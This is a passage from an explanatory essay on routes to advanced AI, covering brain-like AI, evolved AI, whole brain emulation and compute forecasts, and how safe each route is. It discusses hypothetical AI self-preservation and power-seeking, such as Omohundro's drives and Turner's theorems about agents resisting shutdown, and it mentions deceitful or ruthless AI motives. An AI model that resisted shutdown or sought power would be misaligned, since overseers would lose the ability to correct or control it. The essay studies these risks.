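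The sine wave example illustrates well what understanding could save, but it works because people know what that circuit computes. Nobody knows what the cortex computes, so the size of the saving there is a guess. The genome argument is also weaker than it looks, because a short program can be extremely hard to find. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* says that a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet they took many years to develop.

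### How fast, and in whose hands

If Byrnes is right about the compute required, tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence once the method was known. The European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would be 500 times too high to cover such a training run, and monitoring large data centres would help little. He also expects the step from unimpressive prototypes to superintelligence to take 0–30 person-years of research and at most about two years. He thinks a system that does not learn by imitation must work out nearly everything for itself before it is useful at all, so most of the difficult research is over by then, and developers can make the system larger and faster and run more copies of it.

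The commenter expects a slower transition. Early versions of the new algorithm would be inefficient, so they would first work on huge clusters, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. Developers could also combine these early versions with language models or add imitation to make them useful sooner. Go programs took many years to pass through the range of human ability, and the commenter estimates that going from a skilled amateur to far beyond the best player would take 30 to 300 times as much compute. The slower transition seems more likely if efficiency improves gradually. Byrnes's forecast depends on most of the improvement coming at nearly the same time as the first success.

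Clune thinks advanced AI is unlikely to arrive suddenly any time soon, but he finds a sudden arrival easier to imagine with his route than with the manual one. Adding the last missing ingredient could start an open-ended process in a system that had previously done little. Small teams could also start work on his route immediately, though finishing might require compute that only a few organisations have. Emulation is the least likely to arrive by surprise. By the memo's estimate, scanning a brain in one year would take about 16,000 microscopes and one to two thousand laboratory staff, which would be hard to hide.

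### Motives and inspection

The routes might also produce systems with different motives. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes attributes about 99% of a language model's competent behaviour to imitation of people. In his example, which uses made-up numbers, an untrained network would produce a hard mathematical proof with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. Next-token training would raise this to 0.1%, and later training would raise it to 1% and then 30%. Nearly all the improvement, counted in factors of ten, comes from training on human text, which also gives the model ordinary human decency.

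A brain-like system would pursue whatever its reward function had trained it to pursue, instead of learning by copying people in this way. People have built-in social drives, but a programmer would have to write equivalents for the system, and nobody knows how. Byrnes therefore expects such a system to be ruthless by default, even though its algorithm would resemble the brain's. By the same reasoning, he expects language models to become more dangerous as developers rely more on rewards for success. If he is right, the training method matters more than the resemblance to a brain.

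Clune also expects his route to give researchers less control over the AI's values. Copying the competition in nature could be the fastest way to succeed, but it might produce a violent, jealous and deceitful AI. He thinks people would understand a machine better if they had built it piece by piece, but concedes that large networks may already be so hard to understand that the difference hardly matters.

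An emulation would start with human motives. Bostrom compared several routes, including emulation, in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Eth (2017) discusses three of them in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*. De novo AI comes from programmers' own ideas, neuromorphic AI borrows some features of the brain, and an emulation copies a whole brain. Bostrom ranked neuromorphic AI as the most dangerous because it would be messier than de novo AI, and so harder to give chosen values, and would lack the compassion that an emulated person might have. Eth draws this as a J-shaped curve, in which safety falls at first as a system becomes more like a brain, then rises steeply for a near-complete copy. Byrnes's brain-like AI would be near the bottom of the curve.

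Eth adds that psychologists could use existing methods to screen emulations for antisocial tendencies. But this depends on an accurate copy. According to the memo, slightly wrong rules for changing connections could alter an emulation's personality and emotions, much as long-term drug use can alter a person's. People who seem trustworthy can also behave differently once they have far more power.

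Bostrom and Eth disagree about whether emulation should come first. According to Eth, Bostrom leans towards de novo AI, because it would eventually be the most powerful kind and the world would have to survive its arrival anyway. Starting with emulations would add another dangerous transition. Suppose the arrival of emulations has a 5% chance of ending in disaster and the direct arrival of de novo AI has a 30% chance. Emulation first is then better only if it lowers the later risk from 30% to below 26.3%, since

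1 − (0.95 × 0.737) ≈ 0.30.

Eth thinks it would, because copies of able and ethical people could work on the problem much faster than biological people. He cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that emulations might typically run a thousand times faster. On the memo's figures, emulations would run five times faster and cost at least $20,000 an hour, far more than ordinary researchers would cost for the same work. The case for developing emulation first therefore depends heavily on computing cost.

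### The cheapest route first

Forecasters often assume that the cheapest sufficient route will arrive first. Cotra used a version of this rule to turn compute estimates into dates. She divided her probability among several hypotheses about how much compute would be enough, with 5% on the lifetime anchor and 10% on the evolution anchor. She put most of the rest on roughly brain-sized networks trained by current methods. She then projected how much compute a project could afford each year, allowing for cheaper chips, larger budgets and better algorithms. Under each hypothesis, transformative AI becomes possible once a project can afford the required compute. Her median date was around 2050.

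The rule assumes that researchers will have the right ideas and data by the time the compute is affordable, and that somebody will pay. A route really arrives at the latest of several dates:

arrival = max(compute affordable, method known, data collected).

The first route to arrive will be the one whose method, data and affordable compute are all available earliest, which may not be the one that needs the least compute. If a route that needs little compute depends on an idea nobody has until 2045, a route that needs more compute but uses a known method will arrive first if that compute is affordable in 2035. Computers fast enough to run a spiking model of the brain already exist, so emulation is now limited by data.

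Cotra gave the lifetime anchor little weight partly because it implied that companies could probably have built transformative AI already. DeepMind's AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, used about 10²³ FLOP in 2019, and 10²⁴ would have cost only about $10 million. Firms that could afford this had not built transformative AI. Byrnes replies that they could not run an algorithm that nobody had invented. Cotra's argument is evidence against the idea that known methods need very little compute, but not against the idea that an unknown method might. GPT-4 later used twenty times the compute of a human lifetime without being transformative, which both Cotra and Byrnes could have predicted.

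In 2022 Cotra brought her median forward to about 2040. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a task every two to three years. The two estimates of efficiency gains in language models discussed earlier, 22,000-fold and 3,360-fold over eleven years, imply a halving every nine to eleven months. The comparison is imperfect, because much of the gain may occur only at large scale. Her framework still captured the possibility that rapidly growing compute could produce rapid progress without a new theory of intelligence, which many forecasts of the time missed.

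It is harder to estimate how likely a route that needs little computing is to stay undiscovered. Byrnes concedes that valuable technologies are usually invented soon after they become possible. His exceptions include wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and a new shape of baseball bat introduced in 2025. These are weak parallels, since few people were looking for them, whereas companies spend billions on AI. Difficult mathematics is a better comparison, because many capable people can miss a short proof for decades.

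A brain-like algorithm might also stay obscure because it has to compete with already capable language models. Until it works well, it earns no money and attracts few researchers, and lock-in makes this worse. Small tests might not reveal its promise either, as the scaling curves for LSTMs and transformers suggest. An undiscovered route that needs little compute is therefore possible, but these reasons don't establish how likely it is, and Byrnes presents his own forecast of 5 to 25 years as a guess.

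### Whether capable agents converge anyway

The strongest reason to doubt that these differences in motive matter is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals have reason to seek the same means. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Stephen Omohundro argued that a sufficiently advanced goal-seeking system would tend to protect itself, keep its goals unchanged and acquire resources, unless its designers counteracted these tendencies. Even a chess-playing robot would have a reason to resist being switched off, because it couldn't win games while it was off.

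Alexander Turner and colleagues gave this idea a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a simple case, an agent can either shut down, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among nine others. If the ten states have ten different rewards, the shutdown state has the highest in only a tenth of the possible assignments. In the rest, the best policy is to stay on. The theorems extend this counting argument to more complicated environments with suitable symmetries, and show that for most reward functions the optimal policy keeps more options open.

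The theorems describe optimal policies across all possible goals, but real systems are not optimal, and training does not choose their goals by shuffling rewards at random. A developer might reliably produce a system that has one of the unusual goals for which shutting down is best, or one that follows habits without pursuing a long-term goal. The theorems do not establish how likely either outcome is, and the likelihood could depend on the route.

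An agent that would benefit from something won't necessarily do whatever it takes to get it. Almost everyone benefits from money, for example, but most people don't steal it even when they could get away with it. An accurate emulation might have the same restraint, while a system trained only to succeed might have none. But the objection becomes stronger as capability grows, because stronger selection for success tends to remove whatever gets in the way of success. Byrnes expects this to happen to language models too if developers push them towards superintelligence. Even if all routes eventually led to equally ruthless agents, they could still differ in when those agents arrived and how many groups could build them.

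### Choosing the order

Bostrom recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that reduce the danger, a principle he calls differential technological development. Applied to AI, it would mean favouring a safer route over a cheaper or faster one. This makes sense only if the route affects the outcome and policy can change which route comes first.

It also requires that work on one route does not mostly help a worse one. Eth recommends developing nanoscale probes that could record inside neurons, because emulation probably needs them and neuromorphic AI may not. Bostrom worried that better neuroscience would lead to neuromorphic AI before anyone could finish an emulation. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a forum post, accepts that an emulation would be mostly aligned with human values but predicts that research towards it will do great harm. The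 sceptical memo instead argues against large investments because it sees most of the benefit as depending on a worldwide pause on AI that lasts long enough for emulation to mature, which it considers improbable.

Clune's position shows how hard the principle is to apply. He thought his route was more dangerous than the manual one but publicly urged more people to work on it, reasoning that if it was the fastest route, society would take it anyway and should prepare. Byrnes draws nearly the opposite conclusion about brain-like AI. He wants safety researchers to prepare for it but opposes efforts to invent it. He also worries that campaigns against language models will increase support for their more dangerous replacements.

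### What researchers expect from scaling

These questions would be less urgent if the present route were going to reach advanced AI by itself. In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of those who answered, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Byrnes's impression that same year was that over 95% of people in AI safety and governance treated language models as being on a smooth path to superintelligence. The two groups do different work, and neither figure comes from a random sample of experts.

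AI systems have since become much more capable. Byrnes's test for AGI in 2025 was whether an AI could found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. No AI has been shown to do this, and *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, a summary of his revised series, repeats that benchmarks hide large gaps in AI systems' ability to carry out long projects independently. But agents built on language models did a good deal of independent work in the attack on Hugging Face.

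Such results arguably count against the AAAI majority if "current approaches" includes reinforcement learning and extra computation during use, because those approaches would then have already gone further than most respondents expected. If these methods count as new ideas, the respondents may still have been right about scaling alone, but their scepticism would be poor evidence that AGI is far away.
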